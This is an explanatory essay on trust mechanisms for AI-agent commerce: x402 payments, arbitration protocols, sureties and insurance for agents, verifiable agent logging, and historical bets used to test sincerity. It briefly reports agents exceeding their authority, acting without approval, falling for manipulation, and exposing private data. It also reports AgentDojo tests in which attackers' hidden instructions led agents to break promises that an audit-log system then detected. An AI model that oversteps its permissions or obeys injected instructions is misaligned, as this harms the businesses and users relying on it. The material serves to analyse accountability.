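Many purchases by AI agents, such as one weather report or a single database search, are too small for an escrow job with an evaluator. x402, which launched in May 2025, is a protocol for making such purchases over the web. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a long-unused web status code.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent pays a server. The agent asks for something, and the server replies with its price and payment terms. The agent then signs a payment authorization, and a company called a facilitator submits it to a blockchain and covers the network fee. Payment is usually in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

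x402 settles the payment, but it doesn't check whether the weather report is any good. It doesn't even guarantee that the agent gets one. Sun and colleagues tested the standard software in cases designed to make a payment or a service fail. In its default mode, the server does the work before the payment settles, and in both failure cases it worked for nothing. When the researchers made the agent pay first, the agent paid in both failure cases and received nothing.

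They also found that someone could use a payment for one item to get a different item at the same price. Having the payer sign the exact request stopped this, but didn't help an agent that had paid for a service it never got.

The second version of x402 allows escrow as well as payment before or after the service. *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026), which the project accepted in May 2026, describes how refundable payments work. The payer first authorizes a sum, and a chosen party can then collect it for the seller, cancel the payment or refund it. That party may be the facilitator or a program, so the payer still has to find out how it will decide.

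One x402 library on Hex, a public collection of code packages, rejects both upfront payment and escrow, so an agent shouldn't assume that a seller who accepts x402 will also accept refundable payments.

### How much agents use it

x402 is very busy when measured by number of payments. Ling and colleagues counted about 136.7 million between September 2025 and June 2026 on Base, the main blockchain they studied. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

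Much of this activity wasn't trade between independent parties. About 21% of the payments went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets, which may belong to one operator or to customers of the same wallet company. Independent trade was worth between $188,000, the amount shown to have reached named services, and $20.3 million, the amount the researchers couldn't show to be artificial. Even the higher amount is less than half the headline figure.

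An acceptor should give little weight to a seller's long payment history. The network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or roughly a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid them. A seller can pay itself a thousand times at almost no cost, so a payment count is little more credible than the seller's own word. Many advertised services also weren't available. When the researchers contacted 910 of the servers in x402's main catalogue, only 474 replied with a request for payment.

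Companies still seem to expect x402 to grow. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase contributed the protocol to a new x402 Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July with 40 members.

### What happens in a dispute

If a software agent pays for the wrong thing, someone may first have to establish what the seller promised. Two programs that make a deal may leave no shared record of it, such as the emails or signed contract that people usually leave. In June 2026 the American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, and the technology company Integra Ledger published the Legal Context Protocol to provide such a record.

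The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a way to tie a payment to the terms of the deal. Before paying, the buyer's agent downloads the terms and checks that they match a digital fingerprint quoted for the transaction. The payment record includes that fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree, either side can compute the fingerprint again from its copy and compare it with the recorded one, because changing even one word of the terms would change the fingerprint.

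The protocol would stop Pascal's mugger from denying that he had promised 1,000 quadrillion happy days, but it doesn't hold money, block bad payments or make an agreement enforceable. Pascal would still have to find the mugger, and an arbitrator would still have to decide whether the mugger had kept his word.

The terms can also name an arbitration service and a governing law. In an example from the Legal Context Protocol, the company MedTech has signed a commitment to a particular model of a product, and a dispute goes to arbitration. The winner can enforce the award in more than 170 countries under the New York Convention, a treaty on arbitration. This helps against a company with an address and assets, but not against an anonymous agent with no funds.

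Arbitration also costs far too much for a 32-cent purchase. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4*, an advisory part of the standard, suggests escrow for valuable commitments. For large numbers of cheap transactions, it suggests having a trusted program compare what the seller promised with what it delivered, before or around the time of payment.

Circle, which issues USDC, wants to connect arbitration directly to payment. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described the plan in an interview published in October, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026). AI jurors or arbitrators would work alongside human arbitrators on Circle's Arc blockchain, reviewing disputed work by AI agents and deciding whether to release the money. Allaire also mentioned staking, but didn't present the system as available yet. The system would supply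 the dispute process that ERC-8183 lacks, provided the AI arbitrators judge work better than the Qwen models did.

Outside the blockchain world, the American Arbitration Association's international division released an optional AI arbitrator in 2025, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*. ERC-8183's official page still marks it as a draft, but people can already use programs built to it. docs.rs' *erc8183 0.5.0*, the documentation for a code library, lists one on the Monad blockchain that pays in USDC.

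| System | What it settles | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | whether the buyer paid | live |
| Refundable x402 payments | whether the seller keeps the money, once a chosen party decides | accepted specification; support varies |
| ERC-8183 | whether the provider gets the money, once the evaluator decides | draft standard with working programs |
| Legal Context Protocol | which terms applied | published and free to adopt |
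| American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator | disputes in which the parties choose to use it | live |
| Circle's arbitration plan | whether to release money for disputed work | proposed |

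## Insurers and sureties who stand behind a claim

An honest claimant with $200 can't post a $500 stake, and escrow doesn't protect money that the claimant needs to do the work. A third party can help with both problems by promising to pay the acceptor if the claim is false. Builders, for example, often have to get a performance bond, under which a surety company pays if they don't finish the job.

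A third party can also back many promises with one pool of money. Suppose 1,000 claimants each need a stake of $125 and each has a 2% chance of failing. If they all post their own money, they tie up $125,000. A surety that backs them all expects about 20 failures. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than 35 is below one in a thousand, so a reserve of $4,375, which covers 35 failures, is nearly always enough.

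But AI agents may not fail independently. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective products, leaving an insurer with thousands of identical claims at once. If the 1,000 claimants were agents running on the same model, one fault could use up the surety's reserve in an afternoon.

### What a premium reveals

The third party also has to name a price, and it loses money if the price is too low. Suppose an insurer charges $8 for $100 of cover and spends a quarter of that on costs and profit. The other $6 has to pay for claims, so the insurer must expect to pay out on about 6% of these policies. In general,

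chance of a payout = premium × (1 − share for costs and profit) / cover.

This assumes that each payout uses the full cover. If the average loss were $50, the same $6 would pay for claims on 12% of policies.

The result is useful to an acceptor who knows nothing about the claimant, but it isn't the chance that the claim is false. An insurer pays only when somebody establishes a failure, and it sometimes pays when there wasn't one. The chance of a payout is

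(1 − *p*)*q* + *pe*.

Suppose the arbiter wrongly judges 2% of true claims to be false, and the insurer pays out on 6% of all claims. If the arbiter catches 80% of false claims, about 5% of all claims are false. If it catches only 8%, two-thirds are false. A low premium is therefore reassuring only when someone would notice a false claim. If nobody could ever show that Pascal's mugger had broken his promise, an insurer could insure the promise for almost nothing.

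The insurer also has to be independent, since a claimant that owns its insurer can get whatever price it likes.

### When nobody will insure a claim

If a quarter of the premium goes to costs and profit, an insurer that sees a 75% chance of a payout has to charge $100 for $100 of cover. Nobody would pay more than that, so the insurer can't sell cover for a claim it thinks is more likely to fail. If no independent surety will cover a claim at any price, one explanation is that they all think it is probably false.

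Another problem is that insurers don't know the odds of a payout. An insurer that thinks the chance could be anywhere between 1% and 40% may charge as if it were 40%, about $53 for $100 of cover, or decline. This kind of uncertainty, called ambiguity, affects AI agents in particular because insurers have few past claims to learn from, as Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports.

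Demand may also be too small. If an insurer had to spend $50,000 assessing a new kind of claim and drafting a policy, it wouldn't do so for 100 customers paying $8 each, however honest they were.

A surety's refusal is much stronger evidence against an applicant in an established market than in a new one, where the applicant may simply be the first person to ask for that kind of cover. If sureties turn down half of bad builders and 5% of good ones, a refusal divides the odds that a builder is good by 10. If they turn down 98% of false claims about some new technology and 90% of true ones, a refusal divides the odds that a claim is true by only about 1.1.

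### Who bears the loss in the end

If a claimant fails to perform, a surety pays the acceptor and normally expects to recover the money from the claimant, who agreed to this when taking out the bond. Sureties therefore check a claimant's assets and record much as a bank would before making a loan. An insurer normally bears the loss itself, and the policyholder pays only the premium and perhaps a deductible, which is the first part of any loss.

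This matters a lot to a fraud. In the $100 example, honest delivery costs $40. The arbiter catches 80% of false claims and wrongly condemns 2% of true ones. Suppose the acceptor requires $125 of protection and a third party charges $10 to provide it.

| Who stands behind the claim | Fraud's expected profit | Honest claimant's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant, with a posted bond | −$3.75 | $53.75 |
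| A surety that recovers every payout | −$10 | $47.50 |
| A surety that recovers half its payouts from frauds | $40 | $47.50 |
| An insurer, with no deductible | $90 | $50 |

The acceptor gets the same protection in every row, breaking even on average when a claim is false. But a fraud makes money in the last two rows, so cover by itself is not evidence of honesty. The stake *S* in the deterrence condition is only what the claimant personally loses, while the indemnity condition uses the amount the acceptor receives. These amounts can be very different when a third party pays.

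Liability policies also commonly exclude deliberate fraud by the policyholder, so a swindler's own policy may not pay the acceptor for the swindle. A surety bond is usually safer, because the surety generally has to pay an innocent acceptor even if the claimant lied to both of them.

### Moral hazard and adverse selection

Insurance can make people less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose the operator of an AI agent could spend $3 on an extra check that cuts the chance of a $100 loss from 10% to 5%. The check would save an uninsured operator $5 on average, so it is worth making, but it would save a fully insured operator nothing. A deductible of more than $60 would restore the incentive, because the check would then save the operator more than $3 on average.

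People who accept offers can become careless too. A customer whose losses are covered has less reason to limit an agent's permissions or to question an extravagant offer.

Shavell's remedy was for insurers to observe how careful their customers are and price their coverage accordingly. This may be easier with software than with people, since a program can record everything an agent does. The San Francisco startup Harbor plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026).

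Adverse selection arises before anyone buys the policy, when claimants know more about their own reliability than the insurer does. Suppose half of them fail 2% of the time and half fail 10% of the time. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone $8, based on the 6% average. The reliable claimants then pay $8 for cover that should cost them about $2.70. If they stop buying it, the insurer has to raise the premium to about $13.30 for the rest.

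An acceptor can keep reliable claimants in the insurance pool by insisting on cover. A reliable claimant who expects to make $60 from a deal will pay $8 for the cover needed to get it. But the acceptor still learns only that the average claimant in the pool fails 6% of the time.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a common procedure for insuring jobs done by AI agents. Two of the paper's seven authors work for t54.ai, which publishes the standard's code, and a third works for Virtuals, which has its own protocol for commerce between agents. These three therefore have a business interest in the idea, while the other four work at universities, Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind.

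Under the standard, a customer's protection depends on what they have to hand over. If an agent is making a slide deck, the customer risks only the fee, so the fee goes into escrow until an evaluator approves the work. If the agent is trading currency, it needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result. The fee still goes into escrow, but an underwriter can also assess the risk and, for a premium, cover the money being traded.

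In the paper's example, a user called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars and agrees to a $2 fee. The underwriter asks Andy for a premium of 20 cents and the agent for $1 of collateral. Once both have paid, the system releases the $10. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt, which the evaluator compares with the signed agreement. If all the money disappears in a way the policy covers, Andy receives $1 from the agent's collateral and $9 from the underwriter. If Andy won't pay the premium or the agent won't post the collateral, the job goes ahead only if Andy accepts the whole risk.

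At that premium, the underwriter breaks even before costs if about 2.2% of such jobs end in a total loss. But $1 of collateral wouldn't stop a thief, who would still be $9 ahead after losing it. The underwriter has to identify dishonest agents beforehand or find them afterwards.

Hua and colleagues tested the underwriting in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. The average chance of failure was 15%, and a typical job put about $55 at risk. The underwriter demanded more collateral for riskier jobs and based the premium on the expected loss that the collateral didn't cover. It then added a percentage called the loading for costs and profit. (In the $8 example, where a quarter of the premium goes on these, the loading is a third.)

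With perfect estimates of risk and no loading, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended 1,412 in debt. With a 100% loading, they bought cover for only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. The higher premium drove away users with safer jobs, which is adverse selection on the buyers' side. The underwriter did best with a 60% loading, ending with 9,431.

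The collateral also prevented some bad jobs. Agents often refused to post large amounts, and half of these refusals ended in the job being cancelled. Because riskier jobs required more collateral, these cancellations cut failures by 12% to 23% in the runs that varied the loading. The measures don't count what users lost when a useful job was cancelled.

Mistakes by the underwriter produced the strangest results. When it missed every real risk, cover was nearly free, users bought it for 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended 67,483 in debt. In the runs where it missed many risks, users' losses fell by as much as 91%. But the simulation counts every covered user as fully compensated even when the underwriter has run out of money, whereas real users would have found their policies worthless.

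Other assumptions help the scheme. Users judge an agent from 100 past transactions, which a stranger with an extravagant offer is unlikely to have. Everyone learns whether each job failed, so the arbiter never makes a mistake. Jobs fail independently of one another, and agents don't become careless when someone else covers the loss. Hua and colleagues chose the numbers to explore the mechanism and didn't try to match real markets. They say the main difficulty is estimating risk well enough to set the premium and the collateral.

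### Verifiable Agent Insurance

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap the companies' liability for harm at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. The paper proposes a system in which the company providing an agent would stand behind specific promises about what the agent will do.

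Despite the name, this is a bond rather than insurance, because the provider deposits its own money and no third party takes on the risk. It resembles Recourse, the system for compensating customers after an agent's mistakes, but lacks the recovery procedures that Recourse requires.

The provider first registers a promise that a program can check, for example, that an email assistant will write only to people on a given list. The provider then sets a fixed payout for breaking the promise and puts a reserve into an escrow program on a blockchain. In the paper's example, the payout is 0.1 ether and the reserve is 1 ether, enough for ten payouts.

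While the agent works, software records each tool it uses, the details of the request and the result. After every entry, the software signs a digital fingerprint of the record so far and sends it to the user. It also signs each action before the agent takes it, so the provider can't secretly leave one out. The provider keeps the full record because it may contain private data, but if the record is later changed, it will no longer match the user's fingerprint.

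A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a challenge and posts a small bond. The provider then has three days to send the record to an independent verifier, which checks the fingerprints and runs the agreed test. If the test finds a violation, the user gets the payout and the bond back. If it doesn't, the provider keeps the bond. A provider that sends nothing, or sends an altered record, loses automatically.

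Recording a session costs less than a cent in network fees, and the verifier can check 10,000 entries in about a third of a second.

Hua and colleagues tried the checks on three sets of test tasks. AgentDojo exposes agents to hidden instructions from attackers, τ³-bench gives them customer-service work for an airline and a shop, and ClawsBench gives them office work. Overall, the checks found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any. The main problem was that agents often recorded a customer's consent only in conversation, which a simple program can't interpret reliably. When the researchers changed the software to store consent and similar information as structured records, detection rose to 79.8%, while false positives rose from 6.7% to 7.4% of runs without a violation.

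The overall figures combine very different results. The checks caught 93% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, which supplied most of the violations. In customer service they caught only 18%, and 60% with structured records. ClawsBench had eight runs with violations, too few to show much. For the customer-service and office tasks, three AI models voted on which runs contained violations, and they agreed with human reviewers on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

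The table uses these results as *q* and *e* for a deal priced at $100. As before, honest delivery costs $40 and tying up a dollar costs 3 cents.

| Tasks and records | *q* | *e* | Stake that covers the acceptor's loss | Most an honest provider would stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original records | 63.6% | 6.7% | $157 | $618 |
| All tasks, structured records | 79.8% | 7.4% | $125 | $578 |
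| Customer service, original records | 17.9% | 1.9% | $559 | $1,228 |
| Customer service, structured records | 59.9% | 1.9% | $167 | $1,228 |

Every row has a workable stake, and better records make it much smaller for customer service. Over all tasks, the smallest stake that covers the acceptor costs an honest provider about $15 with the original records and $13 with structured ones, even though the structured records produce more false positives.

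But these detection rates assume that somebody files a challenge. If users challenged only half of all violations, *q* would be 31.8% with the original records and the stake would have to be at least $314. The system also relies on the provider to install the recording software honestly. That may be reasonable for an established company, but a fraudster could bypass the software.

The violations in the tests came from mistakes or outside attackers. A dishonest provider could look for violations that the checks miss, and would face a much lower *q* than the average. It could also keep every promise about its agent's conduct and still make a false offer. For example, an investment agent may never email a stranger or exceed its spending limit, yet be unable to make anyone rich.

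False positives could also be expensive. At 6.7% per session, an honest provider with ten sessions has an even chance of at least one wrongful finding if users challenge whenever they can. Hua and colleagues don't calculate how large the reserve should be. One reserve covers all of a provider's sessions, and if it runs out, users with later claims have to wait until someone adds more money. Users may also trick an agent into breaking a promise in order to collect. The researchers accept this, arguing that a well-built agent should resist such tricks.

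### What insurers cover and exclude

Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered losses caused by AI because nothing in them excluded it, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. Lyons reports that the form defines generative AI as a trained system able to create content or responses, including text and computer code. That definition seems to include most AI agents built on language models.

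Insurers have to opt in to these exclusions, and by August a growing number were asking state regulators for permission to use them, according to a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies.

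Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of adding exclusions. The insurer QBE said in a statement quoted by Claims Journal that losses still fall within a cyber policy if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Coverage is less clear when there is no attacker, such as when a company gives an AI agent access to its network to fix security holes and the agent itself exposes private data. Some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent that was working as designed as outside cyber cover.

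Specialist policies are starting to fill these gaps. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for AI models that underperform or produce false information. The insurer CFC has added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, 2026). In December the British firm Redberry launched a liability policy for autonomous agents, with premiums based on each deployment's assessed risk (Business Quarter, *Redberry launches liability insurance for AI agents*, 2026).

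The American insurer Cowbell will offer a policy for small and medium-sized businesses from January 1, 2027. It covers what Cowbell calls an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without required approval or falling for manipulation. The policy may pay for money the business can't recover, runaway usage charges and claims by customers (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). When setting terms, Cowbell looks at how well a business monitors its agents, how much authority they have and what controls govern them (Bacudo, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, 2026). In one of its examples, an agent pays a supplier twice, and the supplier then goes into liquidation and can't return all the money.

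Few businesses seem to have bought this kind of cover. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says most haven't, and that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the matter, but the new exclusions are consistent with her account. An AI company without insurance may therefore be reliable but unable to find a suitable policy, or it may never have looked for one.

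An acceptor shown a claimant's policy should check which failures it covers, up to what amount, and whether the acceptor could claim on it. A policy that covers an agent exceeding its authority may not pay when the agent stays within its authority but fails to deliver the promised fortune. Acceptors can also buy their own cover. If a mugger talked a company's agent into handing over money, Cowbell's policy might pay, since it may cover funds lost through manipulation. The company would then get its money back, but the mugger would have staked nothing and would lose only what the insurer recovered from him.

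## Bets and the odds a claimant will accept

An insurer's premium gives some idea of how likely the insurer thinks a claim is to fail, and a bet can do the same for the claimant's own opinion. A claimant who posts a bond and is right only gets the money back, but one who bets and is right also wins something. The odds a claimant will accept therefore depend on how confident they are.

Someone who accepts the offer can bet against the claim, paying the claimant if it is true and collecting if it is false. This is much like paying on delivery when the claimant has also posted a bond.

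### What the odds reveal

Suppose a claimant will lose *X* if wrong and win *Y* if right, and privately gives the claim a probability of *t*. On average the bet brings in *tY* and costs (1 − *t*)*X*, so a claimant who cares only about averages will accept if

*t* ≥ *X*/(*X* + *Y*).

An inventor who says he is 99% sure that his phone battery lasts a year should be willing to risk $99 to win $1, since at 99% he would expect to break even. If he is only 60% sure, he would expect to lose $39 on average. If he turns this bet down but agrees to risk $9 to win $1, he is probably between 90% and 99% sure.

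*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager that five people agreed to in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and a partner staked $240,000 that it won't. These odds imply that MacAskill's side gives such growth at least a 20% chance, and that Moll's side is at least 80% sure it won't happen. MacAskill's side would find the bet attractive whether it was 21% sure or 95% sure.

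The formula also assumes that the claimant gains nothing else by accepting. If the buyer pays $100 for the battery because the inventor took the bet, a fraud who is certain to lose $99 still comes out $1 ahead. The stake must also be large enough to deter frauds. If the arbiter catches 80% of false claims and the rest win the bet, *X* must exceed ($100 + 0.2 × $1)/0.8, or $125.25, ignoring holding costs. That is 25 cents more than the equivalent bond, because a fraud who escapes detection also wins $1.

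### Scoring rules

Offering one bet after another is a slow way to find out what someone believes. A proper scoring rule does it in one step, by setting payments so that people do best on average when they state their real credence. The best-known one, the Brier score, charges a penalty that grows with the square of the error. If the claimant states a probability of *r* and the largest possible penalty is $100, the claimant pays

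$100 × (1 − *r*)² if the claim is true, and $100 × *r*² if it is false.

If a claimant's real credence is *t* and their stated credence is *r*, their average penalty is $100 × [(*r* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*)]. Only the first term depends on *r*, and it is zero when *r* equals *t*.

Suppose an inventor must state the probability that his claim is true and pay $100 times the square of his error. If he says 99%, he pays one cent when he is right and $98.01 when he is wrong. If he is really 60% sure, saying 99% costs him $39.21 on average, and saying 60% costs him $24. Squaring the error gives him a reason to state his real confidence. If the penalty were $100 times the error, he would pay $48 on average for saying 60% and only $40 for claiming to be certain.

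During the 2012 American presidential election, the economist Alex Tabarrok suggested something close to a scoring rule. The forecaster Nate Silver had offered to bet one of his critics, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which hosted his blog, objected. In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), Tabarrok replied that Silver should be willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, between 3 and 4 to 1 on Obama. He suggested that the newspaper could bet part of Silver's salary at those odds, pick the side at random and tell him only after the election.

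If Silver's side of the bet is chosen at random, a bad forecast helps him as often as it hurts him, so his average winnings are zero whatever he forecasts. But the variance of his winnings is proportional to his expected Brier score. The scheme therefore gives him a reason to be honest only if he dislikes risk.

Scoring rules work poorly for the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. An expert who thinks the mugger has one chance in a quadrillion of telling the truth, but reports one in 1,000, expects to lose only a hundredth of a cent more under the $100 rule. A logarithmic rule penalizes such errors more heavily, but it imposes an infinite penalty, which nobody can pay, on an expert who calls something impossible that then happens.

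### Betting as a test of sincerity

People have long used bets to challenge experts who wouldn't listen to them. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, quotes a challenge from about 1651 by chemical physicians, whom the medical schools had shut out. They proposed taking 200 or 500 poor people with fevers and other illnesses, dividing them by lot between the two sides, and counting each side's funerals. Each side would deposit 300 florins.

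Hanson wanted scientists to bet on disputed questions in public markets. His example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died in 1930, when most geologists still rejected it. Wegener could have offered a small bet at 1 to 4, in effect claiming at least a 20% chance that later geologists would vindicate him. Colleagues who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or let his estimate stand.

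Tabarrok argues that a bet costs people more when they don't believe what they are saying, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. He also expects bets to make people more careful, since they have to say exactly what they mean before anyone can bet on it.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* that it makes no sense to hold a view about where unemployment is heading and refuse to bet on it. A long record of winning is better evidence than a single win, which may be luck. Hanson describes Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist who bet on the weather against a bookmaker using odds from the official British forecasters. Over six months he won 80% of about 25 bets a month. The odds against doing so by luck were between 200 to 1 and 10²⁰ to 1, depending on how independent the bets were.

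Judging a small bet can cost more than the bet is worth. Hanson proposes gambling for the judge's fee. Suppose two people have staked a total of $10 on a bet, they will spend at most 10% of the stakes on judging, and the judge charges $5. They first gamble the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If they win, 10% of the $50 pays the judge, and if they lose, they don't need a ruling. Apart from the fee, the average stakes stay the same, but the bet becomes riskier for both.

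### A sincere believer loses £500

In January 1870 John Hampden, who believed the earth was flat, advertised in the journal *Scientific Opinion* that he would stake up to £500 against anyone who could show him a curved railway, canal or lake. That was roughly £75,000 today, according to the Law Gazette. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who had worked as a surveyor and was short of money, asked the geologist Charles Lyell whether to accept. Lyell thought a plain demonstration might stop "these foolish people".

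Wallace and Hampden's agreement, printed in *Letters to John Hampden*, put both stakes in Coutts' Bank, to be released by John Henry Walsh, editor of *The Field*. Bad weather would extend the deadline, and the death of either man would cancel the bet. Each side ended up with its own referee, and Walsh served as umpire. Wallace had asked that Hampden's referee be someone in a public position whom Hampden didn't know, but Hampden chose William Carpenter, a printer who had written a book arguing that the earth was flat.

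They met on a straight six-mile stretch of the Old Bedford canal in Norfolk. Wallace describes in his autobiography how he put a telescope on one bridge, a black band on the other, and a pole with a disc on it halfway between them, all at the same height above the water. The disc would cover the band if the water was flat, but would appear about five feet too high if the water curved with a round earth.

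The disc appeared well above the band. Carpenter signed a sketch of the view as accurate, but said it proved nothing because the telescope wasn't level. Wallace borrowed a surveyor's level and set it up. Carpenter looked through it, decided the marks lay in a straight line and jumped for joy. Hampden declined to look through either instrument and took Carpenter's word for it.

Walsh ruled for Wallace and paid him the £1,000. Although Hampden had approved the plan beforehand, writing that it "cannot fail to be thoroughly convincing one way or the other", he now called Walsh and Wallace thieves and swindlers. He wrote to Wallace's friends and learned societies, and warned Wallace's wife that her husband might come home with every bone in his head smashed. He kept up the abuse for more than 15 years, despite several libel convictions and at least two prison terms.

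By Wallace's account, Hampden firmly believed that the experiment had shown the earth to be flat, and that no honest man could think otherwise. His £500 stake was good evidence that he was sincere, but no evidence about the shape of the earth. A stake mainly keeps out people who know they are lying, so anyone who accepts an offer should also demand a stake large enough to cover what they could lose.

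Leaving the money with Walsh didn't secure the bet either. Hampden demanded his deposit back before Walsh paid it to the winner, and later sued Walsh for it. Walsh's lawyers said the agreement was a way of settling a scientific question, but in January 1876 the Queen's Bench Division held in *Hampden v. Walsh* that Hampden had simply wanted "to back his own opinion". The agreement was therefore a wager, which was void under the law of the time, and a loser could reclaim his deposit from a stakeholder who hadn't yet paid the winner.

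Wallace had promised to cover Walsh against any loss. A jury had awarded Wallace £600 in libel damages, but he couldn't collect because Hampden had transferred his property to his son-in-law. Wallace used the judgment to negotiate the bill down to £277. Including the lawsuits and prosecutions, the bet cost him considerably more than the £500 he had won.

### Betting on the end of the world

In January 2017 Caplan bet Yudkowsky that AI wouldn't end the world by January 1, 2030. Yudkowsky couldn't collect winnings after the end of the world, so Caplan paid him $100 at once, which he could spend in the meantime. If the world is still there at the deadline, Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation (Caplan, 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

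The terms leave little room for argument. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the earth, even if someone argues that they are living in a simulation. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. A third party accepted by both men would settle anything unclear, and the debt passes to the heirs if either dies.

Each man stands to gain or lose $100, but the odds are not even because Caplan has to wait 13 years to be paid. If he could have earned 2% a year above inflation elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to about $129, so the bet makes sense for him only if he thinks the world has at least a 65% chance of surviving. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky seems to give AI at least a 35% chance of ending the world.

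The second inference is weak because Yudkowsky could have borrowed the money. A loan at 2% would cost him $129 in 2030 instead of $200, and a bank couldn't collect after the end of the world either. Unless he couldn't get a low-interest loan, he must have had another reason to bet. He asked Caplan to announce an unusual one, that he was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world. Caplan regards the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

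The first bet is still running. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation in 2030. Doubling the money in under four years requires a real return of more than 18% a year, so this bet is much worse for the pessimist. Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, though he thinks they should.

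Prepayment moves the risk of default to the optimist. Caplan has to trust Yudkowsky to pay in 2030, and escrow can't help, because money locked up until then is no use to someone who expects the world to end first. The growth bet has a milder version of this problem. If a boom made everyone rich enough to halve the value of a dollar to MacAskill's side, they would need to give the boom a one-in-three chance, instead of one in five, to justify their stake.

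Anyone considering a claimant's bet should ask when the claimant would have to pay and what the money would be worth to the claimant by then. For example, someone who sincerely believes that money will be worthless by Friday will readily promise to pay a million dollars on Saturday.

### Long odds on UFOs

In June 2023 a LessWrong user named RatsWrongAboutUAP offered to bet that some UFOs have an extraordinary explanation, such as aliens or time travel. Other users named their odds and the most they would pay out. RatsWrongAboutUAP sent them money immediately, and they would owe a payout only if the LessWrong community came to think, within five years, that such an explanation was more than 50% likely. Nine people soon received a total of $4,864. In July Yudkowsky agreed to put up $150,000 against $1,000.

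Someone who pays $1,000 for a chance at $150,000 breaks even if that chance is about 0.7%, or 0.85% if the money could have earned 5% a year. So the bet didn't show that the believer thought aliens were likely. It was much stronger evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, because he had to be more than 99% sure that he wouldn't have to pay. If a claimant professes certainty but will bet only at 150 to 1 in their own favour, the person taking the other side has a reason to doubt them.

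The payments showed that the offer was serious. Some readers had thought it looked like a scam. One put the chance that it was genuine at about 15%, then raised this to about 70% when an established user confirmed receiving roughly $2,000. A modest payment had therefore increased that reader's odds about 13-fold.

The wording caused more trouble. An archaeologist warned that if "leftovers of an ancient civilization" counted as an extraordinary explanation, ordinary excavations might soon settle the bet. Another user wanted to exclude philosophical arguments that we live in a simulation. Yudkowsky excluded UFOs first seen after July 19, 2023, in case a secret AI project produced them.

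A threshold of 50% also means that a false alarm could decide the bet. A consistent reasoner's credence today must equal the average of the credences they expect to have later. If they now give aliens a 0.5% chance, they can have at most a 1% chance of ever passing 50%, but up to half of those cases would be false alarms. A believer would worry instead that the truth won't come out in time. In Overcoming Bias' *UFO As Aliens Odds, Spending*, Hanson puts the chance that some UFOs are aliens above 1%, while the median in his polls was about 1.3 in 100,000. Even at 1%, paying $1,000 for Yudkowsky's side of the bet would be a mistake if the proof had less than a two-thirds chance of appearing within five years.

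The believer also had to trust strangers to pay large sums years later. A follow-up offer, *Yet More UFO Betting*, put a price on that risk. Its author would accept 100 to 1 from someone who could document enough liquid assets, and would go down to 75 to 1, giving up about a quarter of the winnings, only if the other side put the money in escrow. Another believer, in *Another UFO Bet*, would accept 50 to 1 but preferred opponents to bet publicly under their real names.

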